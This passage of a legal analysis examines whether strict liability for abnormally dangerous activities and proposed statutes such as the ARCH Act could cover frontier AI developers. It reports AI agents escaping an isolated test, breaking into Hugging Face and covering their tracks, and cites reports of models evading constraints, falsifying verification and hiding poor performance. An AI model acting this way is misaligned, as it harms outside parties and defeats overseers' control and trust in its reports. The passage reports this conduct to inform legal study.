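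Foreseeability can also limit the kinds of harm an operator must pay for. Strict liability under section 519(2) of the Second Restatement covers only "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous". The Court of Appeals of Washington (1984) quoted a comment that confines the rule to harm within "the scope of the abnormal risk that is the basis of the liability". Section 29 of the Third Restatement, which limits the scope of liability generally, has the same effect here. Both Restatements will therefore usually exclude harm from a danger that nobody had thought of.

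The Washington Supreme Court's *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954) shows how narrowly courts can limit strict liability. In May 1951 a logging company was blasting to build a road about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. Mother mink are very excitable while their young are small, and after the blasts they killed 35 or 40 of their kittens. The ranch's manager told the company, which cut its usual charge of 19 or 20 sticks of dynamite to 14 but kept blasting. Foster sued only for the kittens that died after this warning, and the trial court awarded him $1,953.68.

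The higher court reversed the award. It held that blasting is ultrahazardous because of the danger of flying debris and of direct damage from vibration or concussion, not because noise might lead mink to kill their young. It blamed the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink" and declined to use strict liability to protect an unusual use of land. The company had actual notice of the danger by then, so unforeseeability was not the reason Foster lost. Limiting strict liability to the dangers that make an activity ultrahazardous can therefore exclude harms that a foreseeability test would include. How the limit applies also depends on how a court describes the loss. The same court had already held blasters strictly liable when a very large explosion shook the ground and ruined a neighbour's well, so it could have treated the dead mink kittens as property damage from vibration too.

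### Unexpected triggers

Foreseeability matters least for the event that triggers the harm. Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, an operator remains strictly liable even if the harm results from the "unexpectable" conduct of an innocent, negligent or reckless third person, the action of an animal or a force of nature. English law, by contrast, excuses a defendant when an act of God or the act of a stranger causes the dangerous thing to escape.

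vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes that the Restatement specifically takes no position on whether § 522 applies when a third person causes the harm on purpose. That question arose in *Yukon*. Four young men broke into a storage magazine outside Anchorage and set a charge, apparently to hide an earlier theft from the same site. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up on December 7, 1973, damaging buildings more than two miles away. The companies that leased and ran the magazine argued that this deliberate crime relieved them of liability.

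The Supreme Court of Alaska disagreed. It reasoned that the magazine had caused exactly the kind of harm that made it dangerous, and that requiring the "precise details" of the cause to be foreseeable would defeat the purpose of strict liability. But the court still considered foreseeability, using a test from negligence law under which an intervening cause can end liability if, looking back, it seems "highly extraordinary" that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that thieves had broken into their magazines at least six times before, and the court did not think it very unusual for thieves to destroy a building to hide evidence of their crime. A first attack by an entirely unexpected kind of intruder would be a harder case.

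Some Washington judges have given foreseeability a larger role. Justice Rosellini agreed with the result in *Siegler*, but he would have excluded from strict liability accidents caused by an outside force, such as a careless driver hitting the tanker. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), a shell from a public fireworks display went astray and injured spectators when it exploded near them. One possible cause was a third party's negligent manufacture of the shell. A student's case brief, *klein v pyrodyne corp 810 p2d 917 wash* (2014), reports that the court departed from section 522 and held that a third party's act relieves the operator of strict liability only if it was unforeseeable in relation to the activity's extraordinary risk. Negligent manufacture would hardly qualify, since a shell going off in the wrong place is the obvious danger of a fireworks display.

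### An unidentified hazard under the American rule

Under these rules, strict liability can cover harm that happens in an unforeseen way, but generally not harm from a hazard nobody had identified. Suppose a company stores explosives near a town, and a rat gnaws through a cable and sets them off. The company must pay for the damage even if nobody had imagined such an accident. Now suppose the explosives instead give off a vapour that slowly deafens the neighbours, and no scientist had any reason to suspect this. The storage is still abnormally dangerous because of the risk of explosion, but deafness from vapour is a different kind of harm, so the neighbours would ordinarily have no strict liability claim.

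The best argument against this conclusion is the wording of the Second Restatement. Its first factor is the existence of a high degree of risk, and a risk can exist before anyone knows about it. A judge could therefore classify the activity using everything known by the time of the trial. She could then treat the newly discovered harm as one whose "possibility" makes the activity dangerous, which would also satisfy section 519(2). *Heeg v Licht*, an older New York decision quoted in *Spano*, gives some support for reasoning backwards from an accident. After stored gunpowder exploded, the court treated the explosion as evidence that the magazine was dangerous.

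*Heeg* gives the argument only limited support, because people had known for centuries that gunpowder explodes and the judges used the accident to confirm a familiar danger. The Seattle water main decision counts against the hindsight reading. The main had burst, but the court relied on the main's previous record and found that the system was not abnormally dangerous.

Maryland's *Yommer v McKenzie* (1969) is another possible exception. The Washington Supreme Court cited it in *Siegler* as support for strict liability when petrol in commercial storage contaminates groundwater, rather than catching fire or exploding. The case suggests that an activity can be abnormally dangerous because of more than one kind of harm, including less dramatic kinds. But it is not hard to foresee that leaking petrol might spoil a well, and *Yommer* does not establish liability for a hazard that could not have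 been known at the time, which the claimant in *Cambridge Water* needed.

The wording of the Second Restatement still allows a court to adopt the hindsight reading, but the word "foreseeable" in section 20 of the Third rules it out. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that the difficulty of foreseeing AI's harms is a reason for strict liability, but she proposes revising the six factors to account for it.

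## Would a court treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous?

No reported decision up to December 2026 appears to answer this question. Section 20 of the Third Restatement treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable, highly significant risk even when reasonable care is taken. Before applying this test, a court would have to choose which activity to examine. A developer trains a model, runs it internally and releases it to customers, who then use it. A court could find one of these activities abnormally dangerous but not the others.

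### The comparison with blasting

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, he expects a court in an AI negligence case to ask whether the developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have trained a model it did not understand. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the results of that decision too. Weil advocates this rule, but he describes it as covering "all foreseeable harms that arise from the inherently dangerous nature of that activity" and does not claim that it covers unidentified hazards.

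Weil thinks frontier AI development easily meets the condition that an activity not be in common usage, because training and deploying a frontier model takes enormous computing resources. He expects more argument over whether a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care. He thinks it does, because care may not sufficiently reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse or of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. But he accepts that classifying any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts applying existing law mechanically would probably not do so.

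Weil quoted these passages in reply to critics who had written that even he thought advanced AI very unlikely to fit the legal definition. He said this misrepresented his view, which is that courts should extend the category if the evidence persuades them that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction.

The critics also objected to comparing AI with blasting. They argued that people have seen what dynamite does, and experts and the public agree that it is dangerous, whereas advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe and experts disagree about how likely one is. They added that blasters impose a risk on others mainly for their own benefit, while AI could benefit society widely.

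The point about experience has some legal force, since the Washington Supreme Court relied on the Seattle water main's good record when it refused to impose strict liability. But section 20 does not require past accidents. In 1977, two years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Second Restatement named atomic energy as an activity that carries a major risk however and wherever people carry it on. By then, though, scientists broadly agreed about what radiation does to people, and a judge hearing an AI case would not have that kind of agreement to rely on.

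In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) avoids the dispute about extinction and starts from developers' own reports that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. He concludes that advanced AI creates "some degree of risk to digital infrastructure that cannot be fully mitigated". Section 20 requires more than some risk that care cannot remove, which even driving carries. The remaining risk must be highly significant, and it must be a risk of bodily injury or of damage to land or tangible things. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally looked for physical harm, but he thinks they could stretch the rule to cover data theft and financial loss, especially where a hack also leads to physical harm.

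Porcaro also argues that strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. But a judge would still need that research to decide whether the activity is abnormally dangerous, because she would need to know how much danger remains after reasonable care. Strict liability would spare courts this work only in later cases, once a state's highest court had classified the activity and other claimants could rely on its decision.

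### Henson's argument from ignorance

Henson relies more on developers' admissions that they do not know what their systems can do than she does on known dangers. Her main example is software that hospitals use to select patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. Because Black patients had historically spent less on health care, it passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Researchers calculated that selecting by illness would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result.

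Henson applies the Second Restatement's six factors and finds that three favour strict liability: the risk was high, the likely harm was great, and reasonable care could not eliminate the danger. Her evidence on the third is weak, because the manufacturer and the researchers reduced the measured bias by 84% when they changed what the software predicted. A judge who followed Posner would probably ask why the manufacturer had not done this earlier, and would leave the patients to prove negligence. Henson accepts that a court might find this harm foreseeable, because cost is a poor substitute for need.

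Her other example fits her argument better. Researchers found that image-reading software could identify patients' race from X-rays, although nobody had instructed it to, and they could not work out how. Henson imagines a cancer detector with this ability that misdiagnoses Black patients more often than others. For such cases she would add a factor to the test, namely that people cannot foresee the harms of an AI activity even when they take reasonable care. She would drop the factors for common usage and location. A court that found the harm unforeseeable could then treat the activity as abnormally dangerous without weighing the other factors.

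Henson's new factor conflicts with section 20, which requires a *foreseeable* risk. The factor would impose strict liability because the developer could not have known of the harm. Yet Henson, citing a comment to section 20, writes that there is no adequate reason to impose strict liability on someone who neither knew nor should have known that the conduct was harmful. Ignorance is also poor evidence that a risk is high. Under Henson's test, the maker of an otherwise safe AI tool could become strictly liable the first time the tool had a surprising side effect.

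A court could accept part of her argument without changing the test. A developer can foresee that a system it does not understand will sometimes misbehave, even if it cannot foresee how. If the court can also name a harm that could result, such as injuries to patients after an agent disables a hospital's equipment, that risk is foreseeable. If the risk was also highly significant, the developer would have to pay for the harm even if an unpredicted mechanism caused it. The patient whose heart implant failed because of synthetic speech would still have no claim, because nobody could have identified her injury as a risk.

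Henson's comparison with nuclear power supports only this narrower argument. Congress declared in 1946 that atomic energy was "a field in which unknown factors are involved", but radiation and nuclear explosions were already known to kill. Courts could go as far as Henson proposes only if a state's highest court or legislature adopted her revised test.

### Training a model and running it in-house

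Training is the easiest part of frontier AI development to call uncommon, but it may also be the hardest to call dangerous. During training, a model puts nobody outside the company at risk unless it can act on the outside world or somebody copies it. Under Posner's reasoning in the acrylonitrile case, making a product is not abnormally dangerous merely because the product becomes dangerous once other people handle it. A judge could similarly hold that the danger comes from running or releasing a model, not from training it.

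The possibility of theft does little to change this. The explosives in *Yukon* could have gone off without any thief, so storing them was already ultrahazardous, and the break-in only triggered the harm. A model's weights, however, cannot hurt anyone until somebody runs them. Under Section 20, courts also count only the danger that remains when all actors take reasonable care, which excludes a thief's use of a stolen model to attack a dam.

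Training and running a model can overlap. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which they have a model attempt tasks and reward it based on the results. Some of these tasks involve long sequences of actions. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites theoretical arguments that such training may make models more prone to deception, because it favours sophisticated planning. If the model can operate software connected to the internet while it learns, a court would have little reason to treat training differently from running the finished model.

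Developers also run their most powerful models inside the company before or without releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. They do this mainly to speed up and automate their own research, but also to test and monitor other models. Ramakrishnan thinks this might pose serious risks as models become more powerful. He quotes a 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, in which companies described models getting around constraints, falsifying verification and deliberately hiding poor performance.

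Internal deployment fits section 20 better than the other activities do. Only a few companies run unreleased frontier models, and the developer itself sets the task, chooses the safeguards and decides what the model can reach, so it cannot blame a customer for misuse. The claimant would still have to prove a highly significant risk of physical harm that reasonable care does not remove. When models lie about finishing a task, that is evidence that developers cannot fully control them, but it does not show how often a well-contained model would injure someone.

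### Releasing a model

Ramakrishnan's main doctrinal objection concerns the release of models. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell or distribute highly dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, the Supreme Court of Oregon required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than arise from improper use. The Third Restatement's drafters took the same view of gun sales. On this reasoning, a developer that publishes a model's weights has distributed a dangerous tool, and a criminal who uses the model to attack a power station has used it improperly.

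The comparison with a gun maker is less convincing when customers use the model over the internet. The developer then keeps the weights and can monitor customers or cut them off, whereas a gun maker has no control over a gun it has sold. Porcaro suggests holding the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole loss from either.

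But even when a developer hosts the model, section 20 excludes the risk of criminal misuse, as it does the risk of theft, so a claimant cannot use that risk to show that releasing the model is abnormally dangerous. This weakens Weil's argument, which counts misuse among the risks that remain despite care. A claimant would do better to rely on malfunctions that careful customers could not prevent. The Second Restatement's test might not help her with misuse either, since *Burkett* was decided long before the Third Restatement.

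Some advocates would limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan agrees that designing new pathogens is such a capability and that sending emails very efficiently is not, but he doubts that courts could draw a clear line between them. If a court treated a model's ability to carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure without human help as abnormally dangerous, it would then have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code also qualifies, and then in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that these abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create and how strong a justification their release requires, which courts already weigh in negligence cases.

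His objection shows that the boundary would be uncertain, but courts could still draw one. They already distinguish a tanker carrying thousands of gallons of petrol from a car with a full tank, which is also a difference of degree. A judge who classified a capability would also settle the matter for later cases, while under negligence law each jury would judge a particular release. But models change faster than courts decide cases, and developers would need to know in advance which side of the line a new model was on.

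### Common usage and ordinary use

Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread, which would make it harder to call the development of such models uncommon. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that his company's newest model, which has powerful hacking abilities, was "not a special model". Clark predicted that open-source models from China would have the same abilities within a year and a half. A developer could then escape strict liability merely because many others were doing the same dangerous thing.

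The objection applies more to releasing models than to training them at the frontier. By the time an ability becomes widespread, the most advanced developers will probably have moved on to models that few others can build. But a court might consider more than the number of developers. Few organisations pipe water to blocks of flats, yet the House of Lords in *Transco* treated this as an ordinary use of land. The Third Restatement explains the common usage condition partly by saying that the public tends to accept familiar risks. A judge might therefore consider how familiar frontier AI has become, and many people already use models from the companies that develop it.

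Ordinary use of a released model is the weakest candidate for strict liability. Under the Second Restatement, an activity is in common usage if "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community customarily carry it on, and asking a chatbot for help with a letter easily qualifies. Henson replies that people cannot accept a risk they do not know about. Only 30% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey correctly identified all six examples of AI in daily life. She also describes Dolores Millam, whose doctor told her to stay off a broken leg for at least six weeks after surgery. Her insurer used an algorithm that predicted she would need only 15 days in a nursing home, and stopped paying soon afterwards. Henson says Millam would never have known about the algorithm if she had not sued.

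Henson's reply is a good reason to doubt that people have consented to AI's risks, but the condition concerns how common the activity is, and she describes AI tools as widely used. An unusual use, such as letting an agent run a chemical plant, could still qualify. The plant's operator would then be carrying on the dangerous activity, so strict liability would ordinarily fall on the operator, not the model's developer.

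These differences between activities make a single rule for all AI hard to defend. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for all AI because an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. He prefers negligence and products liability for most harms, and tailored legislation where an AI activity could cause a catastrophe. He also argues that no current theory of tort law could justify a stricter rule only for harm that AI causes. His criticism does not defeat a claim about one activity, such as running unreleased frontier agents, because section 20 applies to dangerous activities whatever technology they use. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also reject a uniform rule, but they include strict liability among the rules courts should apply to different uses of AI and kinds of harm.

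### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to findings by METR and Redwood Research reported in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The agents were trying to complete the test, and as of late July, the data they were reported to have taken consisted of answers to a test of hacking skill. Porcaro calls this "fairly benign". He also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

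The activity was closest to internal deployment. OpenAI was running the models itself, not supplying them for someone else to direct, so the rule that protects sellers would not help it. Testing hundreds of frontier agents on hacking tasks is also not in common usage, at least for now. As an example of the risks of internal deployment, Ramakrishnan cites the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier company and causing mischief outside it.

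It is much less clear that the danger would have remained if everyone had taken reasonable care. Porcaro calls the incident "a perfect example" of an ultrahazardous activity, but he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If better safeguards would have contained the agents, the case resembles that of the leaking tank car near Chicago, and a court would require Hugging Face to prove negligence. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in would also matter to a negligence claim.

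Other incidents provide some evidence that care may not be enough. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) lists break-ins by OpenAI agents at Ruby Gems and at an Australian government website that contained health information. Several incidents at one company could result from the same poor safeguards, so evidence from elsewhere would be more persuasive. Porcaro mentions that a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation systems during a test there. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the company's spokesman argued that the state was singling it out over a challenge that other major laboratories also face. That argument might help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but a claimant under section 20 could cite it as evidence that the danger remains even when developers take care.

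The lack of physical harm is the clearest obstacle. None of the reports describes injury or damage to tangible property, so a court would have to extend the rule to compensate Hugging Face for stolen data or the cost of its investigation. If the agents had instead disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the harm would have been physical, but her family would still have to show that testing such agents creates a highly significant risk of deaths like hers despite reasonable care. One accident would not prove that, though it would make the risk easier to foresee in later tests.

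### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face has not brought these questions to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. The group does not claim that OpenAI's agents attacked it, but says it had to divert resources to educating the public and regulators about the incident. It relies on California's computer access and unfair competition statutes, and wants an order barring the agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

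Two states have also sued. Florida's attorney general relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and, citing the Hugging Face break-in, has asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. According to NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026), he accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. He counts 80 known incidents, though not all are necessarily confirmed attacks on outside organisations. No court has yet tested his allegations.

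The non-profit group and the states mainly want courts to make OpenAI change its behavior. Strict liability would do little to help them, since it doesn't require a defendant to take precautions.

People seeking compensation for physical harm have tended to bring other claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition among its grounds. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a death, lists the same three and adds wrongful death. Neither lists abnormally dangerous activity. Product liability suits these claimants better because OpenAI offered the chatbot to the public, so the sellers' rule and common usage would both be obstacles to an abnormally dangerous activity claim. Product liability is uncertain too, since Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly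 decided whether software is a product or a service. He concludes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

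## What would the proposed strict liability statutes for AI change?

A legislature can declare by statute that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous. Judges would then not have to decide whether the activity is in common usage or how much danger remains after reasonable care. No American legislature appears to have passed such a law as of December 2026. The proposals differ on whether a developer should be liable for harm from a danger that nobody could have known about.

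### The ARCH Act

The most direct proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a July 2026 model bill that legislators in any state can adopt. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from advanced AI. In earlier recommendations to the Senate, the institute asked for strict liability because the most advanced systems pose risks that "cannot be anticipated and therefore cannot be eliminated through reasonable care" (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

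Section 5 of the Act declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity and makes the developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes. Victims need not prove negligence or a defect. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, argues that such proof is impossible when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety.

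The Act covers companies that develop, maintain or control a frontier model and have carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The number is in square brackets in the bill, so each state can choose its own. The Act defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm.

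According to the institute's summary, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill itself applies that threshold to the developer. A company that had once trained a model that large would therefore also be liable for a much smaller one that proved capable of a catastrophe, even if no one had known of that capability. Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires a foreseeable risk, whereas under the Act a catastrophe caused by the model would be enough to prove the model's capability.

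Harm is catastrophic if it includes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries count if they reach the threshold in a single event or over twelve months across one developer's models. The families of the first victims might therefore have to wait months to learn whether the Act covers them. If only 99 people died, and there was no other catastrophic harm, the families would have to rely on existing law, which the Act leaves in place. The clinic whose vaccines spoiled would have no claim under the Act either.

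Liability is joint and several along the "chain of development", which includes the frontier developers that trained the base model, substantially fine-tuned it or released its weights. If one frontier developer trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and the result destroys $2 billion of property, the victims can collect the full amount from the first developer. If a court attributes 30% of the harm to the second, the first can reclaim $600 million from it, unless the second is bankrupt. The Act exempts independent deployers, cloud providers, users and accredited universities, though they remain liable under other laws. Contracts that pass a developer's liability on to its customers are void. The Act does not require developers to carry insurance.

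Section 4 provides that a developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This covers harm that happens in a way no one predicted. For example, if a city uses an AI agent to reduce its power bill and the agent shuts down the grid in a way no engineer had imagined, the developer must pay.

Section 4 does not help with an unidentified hazard, because the model may have behaved as intended. In the heart-implant example, the model only produced speech. If 100 patients died within a year, their families would have to rely on section 5, under which the developer pays for "all catastrophic harm". That seems to cover the deaths, so the Act goes further than the common law.

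A court could still narrow the proposed statutes. Because section 5 uses the common law's category of abnormally dangerous activities, a defendant could argue that the usual limit on the scope of liability applies too. But the Act's findings describe the dangers of frontier AI broadly, as death, serious injury or catastrophic disruption on an enormous scale, so a judge could count deaths from synthetic speech among those dangers. The Act also excludes from the chain any developer whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable factfinder to call it a proximate cause, the traditional term for scope of liability. The clause concerns remoteness "temporally or functionally", not foreseeability, but many courts test proximate cause by foreseeability, and a defendant would probably ask for the same test here.

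The Act makes developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to run, strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release. Courts would probably treat the foreseeability requirement as an exception to the general rule, since it would otherwise be redundant. A developer would then be liable for harm from an unidentified hazard if it kept control of its model, but not if it had published the weights, even though it cannot recall them once somebody discovers the danger.

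The Act is less clear about models that a company runs only in-house. The declaration in section 5 mentions release as well as development and training, but the clause that imposes liability requires only that a frontier model caused the harm. Reading the Act to cover in-house models would suit its purpose better, because an unreleased agent can also harm people outside the company.

### Rhode Island's bills and their imitators

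Rhode Island legislators took a different approach in 2025. State senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the legislation dealt with accidental harm, when a system "does something harmful that the user never intended". The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some fine-tuned versions of them. It has no catastrophe threshold. The developer is strictly liable for an injury to someone who was not using the model if two conditions are met:

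- the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done the same
- neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Weil (2025), who helped design the Senate version, gives an example in *The Case for AI Liability* of the gap it would close. A user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the theft and that the developer failed to take, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would pay because the user is innocent and a human who did what the agent did would have committed a tort.

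The clinic could also recover if the model was large enough. A caretaker who cut the power to a clinic's refrigerators without checking what was in them would be negligent. If the customer could reasonably have anticipated the power cut, the developer would not be strictly liable and the clinic would have to sue the customer instead.

However, the patient with the heart implant would probably lose. A person who broadcast the same sounds would not be negligent, because no reasonable person could have foreseen the injury. The developer's own foresight is irrelevant under the bill, but liability depends on whether a human who did what the model did would be negligent, and that requires foreseeable harm. The bill therefore covers many harms that occur through unpredicted mechanisms, but generally not harms from hazards no one had identified.

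A developer has two defences. It can show that the model met the standard of care for humans performing the same function, or that the injury resulted from a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. For example, a fraud detector might miss a forgery that any competent clerk would also have missed. These defences largely repeat the first condition, but the developer must prove them.

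Neither version passed. Separate committees held the House bill for further study in February 2025 and the Senate bill in March. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* lists the Senate bill as dead from June 20, 2025. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a close copy, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which leaves out the provisions on modified versions of a model. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* lists the New York bill's return to a committee in January 2026 as the last action.

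The Rhode Island sponsors tried again with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), known as H 8052. It has no computing threshold, so it covers small developers and anyone who fine-tunes a model, and it also protects users. But it makes the two defences "absolute", so that they also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a company carelessly skips a safety test on a driving system, and the system then causes a crash that a competent human driver would also have caused. At present, the victim could sue for negligence if the test would have led to a safer system. Under H 8052, the company could defeat that claim by showing that the system drove as well as a competent human, so the bill would reduce liability in such cases even though it is meant to extend it. FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* lists no action on the bill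 after its referral to a committee in February 2026.

Other states have considered weaker rules. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, much as section 4 of the ARCH Act would. But it does not create strict liability, according to the legal website Humanoid Liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would do the opposite of the ARCH Act. If a frontier developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, the bill would protect it from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, which would bar even ordinary negligence claims for the largest disasters. The bill was still in a Senate committee that spring, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

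### The AI LEAD Act and other federal bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. It would cover financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as injury and property damage. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Liability would be strict only for such a defect, which means the developer would be liable even if it took "all possible care".

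The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that it never designed an ability that emerged during training. But a plaintiff who claims careless design must ordinarily prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced *foreseeable* risks. For a claim about warnings, the plaintiff must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

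The strict claim is less clear. The product must have been defective when the developer sold or distributed it, and dangerous when people used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The danger itself need not be foreseeable. The patient with the heart implant could argue that ordinary listening was foreseeable and that the speech software was defective, even though nobody knew about the defect. The developer could reply that an undiscoverable danger does not by itself make a product defective. The bill neither defines a defect for this purpose nor provides a development-risk defence, so the courts would have to decide.

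The strict liability claim would do little to help Hugging Face, because it applies only to products that the developer has sold or distributed, and OpenAI was running its models internally. A claim for careless design might still succeed, since the bill covers developers who build systems for their own use.

In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. Other proposals in Congress also tend to rely on fault. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for hacking if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, like the AI LEAD Act, combines strict liability with negligence and warranty claims (Stone 2026, *Proposed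 Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Europe and the development-risk defence

The European Parliament proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems in October 2020, in a draft regulation that it asked the European Commission to take up. Operators would have had to pay for harm their systems caused, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. An operator was anyone who had some control over the system's risks and benefited from running it, or who continuously supported it with data and services, so a developer that hosted its own model could qualify. Operators could not have avoided liability by proving that they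 had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, but they would not have been liable for harm caused by *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event.

Parliament defined high risk partly as the potential of an autonomous system to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Unpredictability was therefore a reason for strict liability, as it is in Henson's proposed factor. But strict liability would have applied only to systems on an official list, and someone has to recognise that a system is dangerous before listing it. The operator of a listed system could have been liable for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

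The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which kept liability based on fault but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

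The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and it applies to products that companies place on the European market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it only for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally at all. They must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public was entitled to expect or the law required, but they need not prove carelessness. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, or its causal link to the harm, when the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

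The Directive's development-risk defence could defeat a claim about an unidentified hazard. Under Article 11, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is stricter than asking what a reasonable company would have known. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the same defence in the original 1985 directive, the European Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced available, regardless of industry practice, as long as it was accessible at the time. A developer could not rely on its competitors' failure to run a particular test if accessible research showed that the test would reveal the defect.

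If the patient with the heart implant sued under the Directive, a court would probably find that speech software which disables implants is defective, and the developer's care would not matter. But the patient would recover nothing if the developer proved that no one could have discovered the danger from the scientific knowledge accessible at the time. This defence also takes account of what people could discover while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. A developer that still hosted the model after scientists learned of the danger could therefore no longer rely on the fact that the danger was once unknown.

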